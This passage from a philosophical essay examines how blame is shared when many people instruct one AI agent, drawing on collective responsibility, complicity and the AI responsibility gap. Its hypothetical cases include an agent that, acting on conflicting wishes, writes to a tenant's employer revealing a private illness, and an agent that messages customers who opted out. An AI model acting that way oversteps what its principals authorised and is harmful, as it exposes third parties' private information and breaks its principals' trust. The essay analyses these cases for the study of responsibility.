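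A's dislike of the tenant matters if it affected what A did. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, a person intends an outcome, roughly, if they would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. Suppose A knew about the exemption and denied it to get rid of the tenant. A would have had no reason to lie if the answer could not affect the filing, so A intended the eviction. B, who sincerely believed there was no exemption, would have ticked the same box even then. The formula for blameworthiness leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat as a further part of moral responsibility.

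Partners can also divide their duties. If they had agreed that B would check every tenant's legal protections, A could reasonably have relied on B's answer, and B's failure to check would be worse than the same failure by A. Authority has a similar effect in companies. When an agent follows the highest-ranking person, that person had the power to decide and usually had more means of finding out the facts, while anyone whose conflicting request was set aside did not direct what the agent did.

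Luck is harder to deal with. If C had doubted the notice, the agent would not have filed, and A's careless answer would have harmed nobody. Zimmerman separates the *scope* of blame (what someone is blameworthy for) from its *degree* (how blameworthy they are). A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian is blameworthy for a death, and one who gets home safely is not, but they may be blameworthy to the same degree. Likewise, with better luck, A would have had no eviction to answer for but would have been just as careless.

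Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, think that how blameworthy someone is depends partly on luck. They imagine Willing Willy, who goes along with whatever his group does. Surely he is more blameworthy if the group commits genocide than if it steals a wallet, even though his character is the same. They suggest that the seriousness of what the group does sets a range of possible blame, and that facts about Willy's own agency determine where he falls within it. So if one group of landlords uses its AI agent to evict people and another uses its agent to send rude letters, equally careless members of the two groups may deserve different amounts of blame.

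### Taking part without making a difference

When many people instruct an AI, one person's instruction may have no noticeable effect. In Parfit's best-known example of this problem, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, but each torturer can say that no victim would have noticed their absence. Parfit thought each of them acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

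The people who rate a chatbot's answers are in a similar position to Parfit's torturers. One rater's clicks may change the chatbot's behavior too little for anyone to notice, even if all the raters' clicks together lead it to stop telling poorer students about grants. Unlike the torturers, most raters don't know about this effect, which may excuse them completely. If Parfit is right, a rater who knew and clicked anyway would not be excused because their own clicks had such a small effect.

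Another reply is that such contributions do make a difference, at least on average. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that when harm occurs in jumps, each contribution has some chance of triggering one. If a rater's choice has a one in a thousand chance of making the chatbot withhold the information from a thousand students, the expected harm is one student missing out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can then apply to the case again. Kagan's argument does not apply when a person knows that the outcome is already settled, as when the last member of a twelve-person committee votes yes after the other eleven have done so.

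In *Group Morality* (1987), Frank Jackson drew a different lesson from cases in which everyone's contribution depends on what the others do. He discussed drivers in fast traffic. They would all be safer if they all slowed down, but a driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash. Each driver is therefore right to keep up, even though what they do together is wrong. If Jackson is correct, we cannot infer from a group's wrongdoing that any member acted wrongly.

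The drivers have a good excuse because slowing down alone would make things worse. Few people who instruct an AI have that excuse. The twelfth committee member could have voted no without endangering anyone, and so could a Botto voter who recognized a copied painting but saw that it was going to win anyway. Their votes may have made no difference, but they could have withheld them without sacrificing anything.

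Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, from *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally participate, and for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make", as Collins and de Haan quote it. A person need only do their part in what they see as a shared project. One of Kutz's main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrews took part that no single crew's bombs made much difference. The principle fits some of our ordinary judgments. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference.

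On Kutz's principle, all three partners are accountable for the eviction because they knowingly took part in deciding whether to evict. The number of ballots the agent needed doesn't matter. Kutz allows that people can be accountable to different degrees, especially if some did not understand the harm or would have preferred to avoid it. He also holds that people are not accountable for consequences that no participant could reasonably have expected. If Botto copied a painting that no voter had seen, in a way nobody could have predicted, voting for the image would not make anyone accountable for the copying.

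Collins and de Haan think the principle still implies that people are to blame for too much, partly because of how it treats people with different amounts of influence. One looter might run down the street shouting that the shops are open, while another shyly follows and takes something from a window that is already broken. Kutz holds both accountable for the whole riot. Similarly, one member of a DAO might write a harmful proposal and campaign for it for weeks, while another votes yes in the last hour.

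They also object that Kutz gives too little weight to what participants know about each other. Suppose three siblings set out to protect their youngest sibling from a bully. Two tell the bully off, but the eldest surprises them by beating the bully up. Kutz's principle makes all three accountable for the beating because it is one foreseeable way to protect someone. And Kutz justifies the principle by saying that what a group does expresses each member's will, which seems to require a closer match between members' attitudes than real groups usually have.

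Other critics reject the claim that complicity needs no causal contribution. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in 2007 that a person can take part in someone else's wrong only by contributing causally to it. His view can still count yes voters as complicit, as Kutz's does, because on the NESS test a yes vote in an 11 to 0 decision is a cause of the result even though it was not needed. The two views differ on people who mean to join in but have no effect, such as someone whose vote for a harmful proposal never reaches the server.

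Collins and de Haan propose that the scope of a group member's blame should grow with how far the members share intentions, how much they influence each other, and how much they know about each other's intentions and influence. Each member is blameworthy only for their own contribution if all three factors are absent, and for everything the group does if all three are as strong as possible. Most groups are somewhere in between.

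This account gives sensible results for different kinds of groups. Strangers who click on pictures answer for little beyond their own clicks. Colleagues who cannot see each other's requests to a shared assistant answer mainly for their own. If the operator starts showing everyone the full list, each colleague can see what the requests add up to and object, so the scope of their blame grows. An employee of a large company may only want to earn a living and share none of its aims, so the scope of their blame may be narrow. But a narrow scope does not always mean little blame. Collins and de Haan point out that a person who contributes to a genocide can be extremely blameworthy for that contribution alone.

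### Dissenters, abstainers and people who never read the result

A person who votes against a harmful proposal usually did not cause it to pass, but perhaps should have done more. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone thinks is good, because five members vote no for private reasons. Each member could have put pressure on the others with little sacrifice. One of the five, who stood to lose a lot by voting yes, gets a blameworthiness score of 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who did vote yes gets 0.022, because she too could have tried to persuade her colleagues.

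Dissenters are also responsible for what they do afterward. If A had said no to every question but then signed the court papers without protest, A would be responsible for signing. Some dissent is insincere, as when members make sure that a proposal has enough support to pass and then vote no to protect their reputations. They contributed by arranging the majority, even though they weren't part of it.

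Under some rules, a no vote can cause a proposal to pass. Suppose a DAO with eleven members requires at least six to vote and decides by a majority of votes cast. Five members vote yes, one votes no and five stay away. The proposal passes, but if the dissenter had also stayed away, it would have failed for lack of a quorum. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the dissenter's decision to vote has a degree of responsibility of 1. We would hardly blame a dissenter who didn't know how many others had voted, but one who could see the running count and wanted to stop the proposal made a serious mistake.

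The effect of abstaining also depends on the voting rule. If a proposal needs six yes votes out of eleven, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. If it needs only more yes votes than no votes, and passes by 5 to 4 with two abstentions, each abstainer could have stopped it by voting no and creating a tie. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/6 for someone who supported a proposal that passed by 11 to 0.

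Whether abstainers are to blame depends on their reasons. Someone with a financial interest in the outcome may be right to abstain, as may someone who does not know enough to vote and has no time to find out. The partners' form had no box for "don't know". If it had, and A had ticked it for the exemption, the vote on that question would have been tied one to one and the agent would not have filed. A would have prevented a wrongful eviction without lying or even finding the exemption. Abstaining is much harder to defend when a person knows that a proposal is harmful but does not want to be associated with the argument.

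Many agents report what they are about to do in summaries that many people never read. Suppose the partners' agent had sent them a summary saying it would file on Friday unless one of them objected, and nobody had opened it. Any partner could have stopped the filing with one message, so each failure to respond has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. C might reply that there had seemed to be a 90 percent chance that A or B would object. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, that belief would reduce C's blameworthiness to 0.1 at most. But if all three had ignored every summary for the past year, C had no good reason for that belief. C's blameworthiness is close to 1 if it is judged by what C should have believed, since reading the summary would have taken a minute.

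Responsibility also depends on whether reading the result would have allowed anyone to act. A Botto voter who never looks up which image won could not have stopped the sale of a copy by checking afterward. But in the sales campaign, if the agent keeps sending messages every day, each complaint the departments leave unread is another missed chance to stop it. A false report, like the announcement that Rupert had agreed to the meeting time, would not help most readers, however careful they were.

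## Can the group itself be responsible?

When a group does serious harm and each member seems only slightly at fault, the group itself may seem to be the culprit. A standard example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge in Belgium to Dover in England, killing almost two hundred people. As List recounts, an inquiry found that the ferry's operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards, and one commentator wrote of a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm, because it required a liable individual and did not count the company's general carelessness.

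It doesn't follow that the company was to blame. List thinks some groups can be blameworthy, but warns against inferring this from the shortfall alone. Perhaps individuals sometimes deserve less blame than the harm seems to warrant, and that is an unfortunate fact about morality. Or perhaps we judge individuals too leniently. The philosopher Hein Duijf suggested to List that a shortfall gives us some reason to revise our theory of responsibility, but that we could do so by changing the criteria for individuals. Under the avoidance test, for example, all three partners are responsible for the eviction. Anyone who wants to blame the ferry company has to show that a company, unlike a storm, is the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

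### What makes a group an agent?

List and Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. In List's later version of the account, an agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Even a thermostat arguably meets these requirements, since it registers the temperature, has a target and can turn on the heating.

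A company can meet these conditions through its records, its plans and the work of its staff. No single person has to hold all of its beliefs, and it can hold a view that every member rejects, as the partners' votes showed. But people can act together without forming an additional agent. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share a plan, but List sees no need to count the pair as an agent.

To deserve blame, a group must also meet List's three conditions, which are moral agency, free choice and access to information. List thinks a company can make moral judgments and act on them if its procedures allow it, for example by giving an ethics committee the power to stop a project. For List, free choice requires at least that the company had alternatives and that its own beliefs and goals made the difference to what it did. A company whose board considered a safer plan and rejected it seems to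 meet this condition. If a lone employee had sabotaged the ferry, the sinking would not have been the company's own act.

The remaining condition is access to relevant information, which a group can meet even when none of its members does. Suppose that in the sales campaign, nobody in sales could see the customer records, nobody in IT knew what the agent would do with them, and everyone had good reason to think that another department had checked the list. Each department might then have an excuse. But the company had both the plan and the customers' requests not to be contacted again, and a routine check would have shown that they conflicted.

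### Organizations, teams and crowds

Organizations are the best candidates for group responsibility, but official roles and rules are not enough to make them responsible. They must also be able to respond to moral reasons. A company cannot do this if nobody in it has a way to raise a moral concern, or if such concerns never affect what it does. Handing its decisions to an AI agent could leave a company in this state. For example, if the agent that runs its sales accepts only revenue targets, an employee who thinks the agent's sales messages are cruel has no way to raise that concern.

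One awkward consequence is that a company could then escape blame by being badly organized. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, describe a similar puzzle from the philosopher Garrath Williams. If agents are less responsible when they are less able to respond to moral reasons, then a company with second-rate executives and weak regulators is less responsible for its misdeeds than a well-run one. List would prevent this by requiring powerful groups to show, before being licensed, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. If Townsend Thoresen fell short of that standard, it should never have been allowed to run a ferry. Regulators could require the same of an organization before it lets an AI agent make high-stakes decisions on its behalf.

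A team like the three partners may or may not be an agent in its own right. If they vote on one eviction and then go their separate ways, they have only acted together. If they have managed the flats for years, apply a settled policy on arrears and revise it when it works badly, the partnership has something like lasting beliefs and goals. Even then, a form with three yes-or-no boxes gives them little chance to raise a moral objection. The partnership would have a stronger claim to be a moral agent if the partners also met to discuss difficult cases.

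Botto's weekly voters probably can't be responsible as a group. They may be different people each week, they have no common view about which images are copies, and one week's vote doesn't commit them to anything the next. The DAO that governs Botto is a better candidate because it has a treasury and makes lasting decisions about the project. The DAO could therefore be to blame for deciding to ignore complaints about copying, even if the voters as a group are not to blame for choosing a copy.

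### What can a loose collection be responsible for?

A crowd can be a cause of harm even if it cannot deserve blame. Stephanie Collins, whose work Mansell and colleagues also introduce, argues that users of plastic as a whole, whoever they happened to be, made a noticeable difference to the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of ocean full of plastic debris, although no single company or consumer did. She uses the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson card, the card's being red explains this better than its being crimson, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card too. Likewise, a list of who threw away which bottle is too specific to explain the patch, which would exist even if many of those people had acted differently.

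The people who rate a chatbot's answers can also influence it as a group. If most of them would rather not read about grants for poorer students, the raters together led the chatbot to leave the grants out, even if replacing any one of them would have changed nothing.

Collins denies that a collection like this can have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot form an intention. Collins says the same of people who share a goal and respond to each other but have no procedure for deciding together, such as the plastics lobby. On this view, we can blame each lobbyist for promoting plastic and for encouraging the others, but we cannot also blame the lobby itself.

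Others think a group can be at fault for its lack of organization. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together, and Larry May later defended a similar view. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, considers a person who dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. If several bystanders watched and did nothing, their lack of a procedure for deciding as a group would be a poor excuse. On Held and May's view, they may be to blame because they didn't create one.

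Critics have asked whether such bystanders are really a random collection. Stanley Bates pointed out that the people in Held's examples all talk about what they might do and have at least an informal way of deciding. David Copp objected that a collective cannot be responsible for failing to act unless it has what it would need to act. Petersson adds that there must be some limit on whom we blame, because any two people who did not lift the girder caused the death in the same sense, including people who never knew about it.

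Petersson would blame a loose group only if its members saw themselves as part of a unit that could act, and if seeing themselves that way helps explain what they did. Suppose some regular Botto voters notice that the software keeps copying living painters. They discuss asking the operator to check each winner, but never ask. On Petersson's view, they may be jointly to blame for the next copy, while a visitor who clicked on one picture is not.

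Someone who agrees with Collins could reach almost the same verdict by blaming each regular for not trying to organize the others. That seems enough if none of them tried. If each made a reasonable effort and they still failed, there may be nobody to blame, and it is hard to see why the group should have done better than its members' efforts allowed. As with the fishermen who emptied their lake, much depends on how hard it would have been to organize.

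### Objections to blaming groups

The philosopher Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that talk of a group's beliefs is "plainly metaphorical". For Quinton, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are. List accepts that this may be right about the working class, but not about companies or states. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit in line with their beliefs about the market, and theorists of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players. List argues that we have good reason to think a group's beliefs and goals are real if our best explanations need them.

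Quinton's view also has trouble explaining the eviction, because the partnership's conclusion cannot just be another way of stating what most of the partners thought. Petersson adds that even if we know everything a group's members believe and want, we cannot tell what the group will do unless we also know how it combines their views.

List's argument is less convincing for small groups. Once we know the partners' three ballots and the rule for counting them, we can explain the filing completely, and saying that the partnership believed the arrears were serious adds little. In practice, we can't explain what a company of ten thousand people does this way. But a skeptic could say that this shows only that talking about the company's beliefs is useful.

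Another objection is that groups lack something that blame requires, such as autonomy. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, argues that robots cannot be morally responsible because products of engineering are not autonomous in the relevant sense. People design organizations too, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that some opponents reject the moral agency of both robots and collectives. An important difference is that a company's own members can rewrite its goals and rules. Whether this makes the company itself autonomous, or only reflects the autonomy of its members, is close to the original question of whether the group itself can be responsible.

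Groups may also lack feelings, and it can seem pointless to blame something that cannot feel guilt. List agrees that companies have no experiences of their own and concludes that they have no moral rights for their own sake, but does not count feeling among the conditions for responsibility. Those who think blame requires feeling can still argue that a group feels guilt through its members, as when employees are ashamed of what "we" did.

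Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree about whether a group can be responsible. According to Mansell and colleagues, Tobey Scharding argues that responsibility is inalienable on Kant's view, so a company cannot take on responsibility for what its members did. In the case of the Wells Fargo bank employees who opened bogus accounts, Scharding thinks ethicists should have studied how the workplace's values shaped individual decisions. Amy MacArthur replies that Kant treated the state as a moral person. When members ask what *we* should do, they can arrive at a principle that belongs to the group and not to any of them individually, and MacArthur holds the group responsible for acting on it.

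A more practical worry is that blaming the group shelters its members. A company can apologize and pay a fine while the managers who made the decision keep their jobs, and the cost may fall on shareholders and junior staff who did nothing wrong. But there is no fixed amount of blame, so we can blame the company without blaming its managers any less. The danger is that investigators will stop once they have a verdict against the company. The unfairness of making innocent people pay is a reason to choose penalties carefully, but it doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong.

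Members can also use a group to avoid blame by dissolving it. Mihailis Diamantis, another philosopher Mansell and colleagues discuss, proposes that a company today is the same culprit as a past one if it still has the organizational failing that led to the crime. On his view, if the partners closed their business and opened another with the same form and the same agent, the new business would still be responsible for the eviction. They could also end the old firm's guilt by fixing the form. That would encourage reform, but the tenant might reasonably object that a reformed firm still owes an apology.

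### From the group to its members

If an organized group is to blame, we can't infer that any particular member is. Held made this point in the same article where she argued that random collections can be responsible. A random collection is just the people in it, so if it is responsible, each of them is. An organized group also includes a method of deciding, and its responsibility may be due to that method. List compares the members to a person's muscles and visual cortex, which contribute to what the person does, although the person is the one who acts.

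Unlike muscles, however, members are moral agents, so List holds them individually responsible for the roles they knowingly and voluntarily played in what the group did. Some members, such as managers and officials, carry out the group's decisions. Others, such as directors and owners, authorize those decisions, and still others designed the organization. When an AI agent carries out a company's decisions, there may be no human in that role. Nobody at the company wrote to the customers who had asked for no more mail, so individuals can be blamed only for what they authorized or set up.

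Petersson thinks the connection between a group and its members is closer than this. Sanctions against a group inevitably affect its members, so we should blame a group only if its members can justly share the blame. Petersson calls such members *co-responsible*, which means that what the group did reflects badly on them even if they did not intentionally contribute to it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert disagrees and holds that a judgment about a group implies nothing about its members.

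C answered correctly about the exemption and may have done nothing wrong individually. If Petersson is right, C still has some reason to feel implicated in the eviction, because C saw the decision as one the three partners were making together. On Gilbert's view, we can blame the partnership without deciding whether C is to blame. On both views, C could still be answerable to the tenant.

### Groups that include AI systems

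In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), the philosopher David Storrs-Fox expects AI agents to take over many roles in companies and governments, such as engineer, manager and quality inspector. This would create *mixed groups*, which have both human and AI members. Storrs-Fox argues that when mixed groups behave badly, we can't assume they will be to blame in the way that human groups are.

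Like List, Storrs-Fox thinks only agents with some grasp of moral matters can be culpable, and many philosophers think current AI systems have none. A human group has such a grasp through its members, who can recognize that "we" have cut too many corners and then change what the group does. A mixed group with human members still has this grasp. But Storrs-Fox thinks a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action, and a mixed group can do so only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

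This standard leads to different conclusions about two versions of the sales campaign. In the first, the agent shows its plan to a manager who has the time and authority to change it but doesn't bother to look. The company could have applied moral understanding to the messages, so it can be culpable for sending them. In the second, the agent plans and sends everything within seconds, and no employee can see or stop it. The company's human members may understand that the messages are wrong, but they cannot influence them. By this standard, the company is not culpable for those messages, though it may be culpable for setting up the agent that way.

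Storrs-Fox argues against setting the AI systems aside and blaming the human members as a group, because the humans may not be a group agent on their own. The left-handed employees of a company don't usually have goals of their own as a group, because only the larger organization coordinates them. They would not become a group agent if AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees. The only group agent might be the mixed group of humans and AI systems.

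If this is right, mixed groups could reduce AI responsibility gaps. An action that no individual could foresee or control might still be the action of a group that is fit for blame, and Storrs-Fox concludes that we will often have reason to prevent AI agents from acting except as members of such groups. The 2024 essay leaves open which roles the humans must have, so the proposal is hard to apply. Storrs-Fox returned to the subject in a 2025 talk, "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", at the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

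The argument also assumes that AI systems lack moral understanding. List, who has compared AI systems to group agents in other work, sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated future robot could not meet the conditions for responsibility. If one did, a mixed group might get its moral understanding from its AI members, and it would matter less where the humans were in the group.

### Could an AI turn a crowd into an agent?

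According to List, the main thing a crowd lacks is organization, and an AI that combines people's views might supply it. Whether a group behaves like one agent can depend on how its members' preferences are combined. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as an agent if we can predict its behavior by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from their country's pollution up to a point and was harmed by the world's total pollution.

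The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with preferences of its own. They compared their errors with those of a baseline that predicted no change. When each country adopted its median vote, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6 percent. The reduction was 95 percent under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges people for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3 percent larger than the baseline's.

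The same citizens could therefore look like one agent under one rule and not under another. This was easier to achieve in the simulation than it would be in life, because the researchers gave each country preferences of the same mathematical form as its citizens'. The test also detects goal-directed behavior, which a thermostat can show, rather than moral judgment. Jørgensen and colleagues do prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be an agent in any interesting sense if each member follows a fixed policy that never adapts to changes elsewhere in the system. This result counts against many crowds being agents, possibly including people who always click on the picture they like best.

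An AI mediator can do more than count votes. With the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system, people write their opinions, and the AI drafts statements for the whole group. A reward model selects the draft that the members are most likely to endorse, the members criticize it, and the AI revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in tests with over 5,700 participants, people often preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less polarized afterward.

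A statement that most members endorse is something like a shared belief, but the group has no lasting view if its members agree once and then disperse. To make the group an agent, the AI would also have to record its decisions, detect when a new instruction contradicted them, and ask the members to settle the conflict. The group could then hold consistent beliefs and goals over time and act on them through the AI.

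But it might be unclear whose beliefs and goals these were. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* warns that people may be unable to tell whose views shaped which phrases. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes one precaution, in a system where an AI mediator combines statements from software agents that represent lawmakers. Each agent's position is tied to how its lawmaker voted, so that the software cannot replace the lawmaker's judgment with its own. The share of AI agents in a group also matters. According to *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), a small share helped people agree without changing what they agreed on, while a large share could steer the result.

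Storrs-Fox's condition applies here as well. If members only submit preferences and the AI works out a collective view from them, the arrangement may behave like an agent, but its human members can't apply moral understanding to what it does. To do that, they would need to see what the AI had concluded on their behalf and be able to object and change it. Suppose Botto's voters adopted a lasting policy against copying living painters, and an AI held back any winning image that seemed to violate the policy until the voters had discussed it. They would be much less likely to sell a copy. If they discussed one and sold it anyway, we could blame them as a group, which we could not do when they were only voting on images.

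## Is the AI responsible, or does its part leave a gap?

Suppose the three partners replace their form with a channel where each can write freely to the agent. A wants the tenant's arrears paid by the end of the month. B refuses to spend any more on lawyers. C wants the tenant to keep the flat, because the tenant is seriously ill. The agent writes to the tenant's employer, mentions the illness and the debt, and asks for an advance on the tenant's wages. The letter serves all three wishes, but it reveals something the tenant had told almost nobody, and none of the partners would have sent it.

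The agent was only carrying out instructions when it counted ballots, but with the letter it interpreted conflicting wishes and added a judgment that no principal had made. If the partners could not have expected that judgment, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for it.

### Matthias's argument from lost control

The best-known argument that such acts can leave nobody responsible comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has four premises:

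1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
2. The user of an ordinary machine has this control because the manufacturer has specified what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
3. A machine that learns while in use can do things that neither its manufacturer nor its user could predict or prevent.
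4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility is harder to assign for an elevator that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error, since mistakes are part of how it learns. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but cannot predict what one elevator will do on a given afternoon.

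The first premise is about what responsibility requires, so having many principals doesn't affect its truth, but it does make a strong version harder to accept. If responsibility required control over the outcome, members of a large electorate would not be responsible even for a cruel law they had knowingly voted for. The avoidance test requires only that people have a reasonable way to avoid contributing.

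The second premise describes a handover of control, which is less likely to succeed when there are many principals. Matthias's "operator" is whoever uses the machine. One person may set up a shared agent and read its documentation while others give it instructions. Botto's voters have probably never seen a manual, so they would lack control in Matthias's sense even over software that did not learn.

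The third premise is usually stronger when there are many principals. Matthias points out that a machine that learns in use may meet many people, and nobody can predict how they will influence it. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training does not learn this way, but its behavior still depends on everything in its prompt, including messages that some principals never see. B's refusal to pay for lawyers, which neither A nor C knew about, may have led the agent to write to the employer. But having more principals also means that more people could catch a mistake. If the agent had shown everyone a draft, C would surely have objected.

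The premise also has a weakness that doesn't depend on how many people are involved. People can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly does not rule out an error by a particular elevator. But partners who knew that their agent mishandled private information in one letter out of a hundred would have chosen to run that risk, even though they could not have predicted which letter would go wrong.

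The fourth premise is needed only to show that the gap is unavoidable, and it is often false of shared agents. For example, a few lines of code can count three ballots, so partners who use a language model for that job introduce unpredictability they could have avoided.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses a similar argument to oppose autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their families can never learn who was responsible and why.

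He then rejects the three candidates. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer would be responsible if the aircraft were merely inaccurate, as with long-range artillery, but this aircraft chose its own target. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer. If a machine could suffer as we do, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war instead of a soldier. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

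He compares them with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but too young to be fully responsible. An AI agent may be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the officer. Sparrow claims that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, although the killer also chose to commit it. Sparrow could reply that the client intended the murder, while the officer did not intend a massacre. If so, the officer's excuse is ignorance rather than the machine's autonomy, and we must again ask what risks the officer should have known about.

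Several people often share command of a weapon, which can make responsibility easier to assign. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. One officer may approve the weapon for a region, another may set the rules for when it can fire, and each can be responsible for the limits they set. A company with clearly defined roles could divide responsibility in a similar way, but a crowd has no chain of command. The number of people giving orders does not affect whether the programmers were negligent or whether the machine can suffer.

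In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. One of the partners could do this for the agent. The tenant would then know whom to confront, but the partner's signature would not show that the partner had done anything wrong.

### Could the AI itself be to blame?

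In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares AI systems with companies and states, which are also nonhuman agents that pursue goals and can do great harm. Anyone who accepts that a company can be responsible therefore cannot rule out a responsible AI just because it is not human. List tentatively concludes that an AI could be responsible if it could make moral judgments and act on them. He proposes that regulators permit AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, can be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, object that if human representatives are enough, there was little problem to begin with.

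The comparison is also limited because a company can get its moral understanding from its members, but an AI has no members. An AI agent's principals, however many it has, are not in the same position as a company's members. The partners can tell their agent what they want, but they probably cannot change the values it acquired in training.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that either groups or robots are responsible, for different reasons. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they argue that groups always remain under their members' control. The members give the group its purpose and its way of making decisions, and it can act only through what they intentionally do, so it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right. Hakli and Mäkelä admit that this argument does not fully carry over to robots, which can act without continuous human control.

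The argument may not fully apply to groups that use AI agents, either. The partnership acted through a machine when it sent the letter, and no partner intentionally wrote to the employer. The members therefore had less control over the group's actions than the argument assumes. This does not show that the partnership is responsible, but it removes one reason to say that responsibility must lie with its members.

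For robots, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument depends on how the robot got its values. They grant that engineers might one day build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They then borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, also a philosopher, works twelve hours a day because of values she developed herself. Her psychological twin has the same values because someone implanted them. Only Ann is autonomous, although the two now have the same mental capacities. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like the twin because its values come from engineering.

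People do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a tyrannical soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, later regrets the killing and becomes a peace activist. We would normally hold him responsible for his later choices, despite his father's influence. If a robot changed in the same way by reflecting on its experience, it would seem arbitrary to excuse it merely because engineers had built it. The argument for excusing it is more convincing when its design leaves no room for such a change, or when the developer can reverse the change by retraining the system.

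Current language models can discuss moral reasons at length and sometimes refuse harmful requests, so the claim that they cannot handle moral considerations at all is no longer plausible. Skeptics reply that the models work within objectives people gave them and do not critically reflect on values of their own. The agent that wrote to the employer might have explained medical privacy very well if asked. We could take this as evidence that it understood the principle and ignored it, which would resemble culpable behavior in a person, or that it never connected the principle with what it was doing, which would not.

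If the agent were to blame, that would not by itself excuse the partners, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide.

### Is the gap just the problem of many hands?

Joan Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024) that the AI responsibility gap is not a separate problem. On this view, if AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them through theories of responsible collective agency. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or not moral agents at all, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. The full article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), also defends treating the gap as a problem of either collective agency or many hands.

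One test is whether the people involved could have foreseen the harm if they had pooled what they knew. In an ordinary case of many hands, they often could have. But *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* claims that with some AI systems, no person or group has the necessary knowledge and control. The table applies this test, assuming that neither the operator nor the developer had any sign that the agent might write such a letter.

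| Case | Would pooled knowledge have revealed the harm? | What makes blame hard to assign |
|---|---|---|
| Three partners vote, and the agent files for eviction | Yes, because C knew about the exemption | Many hands |
| Three partners write to the agent, and it sends the letter | No | Many hands and the AI's unpredictability |
| One owner has all three wishes, and the agent sends the letter | No | The AI's unpredictability |

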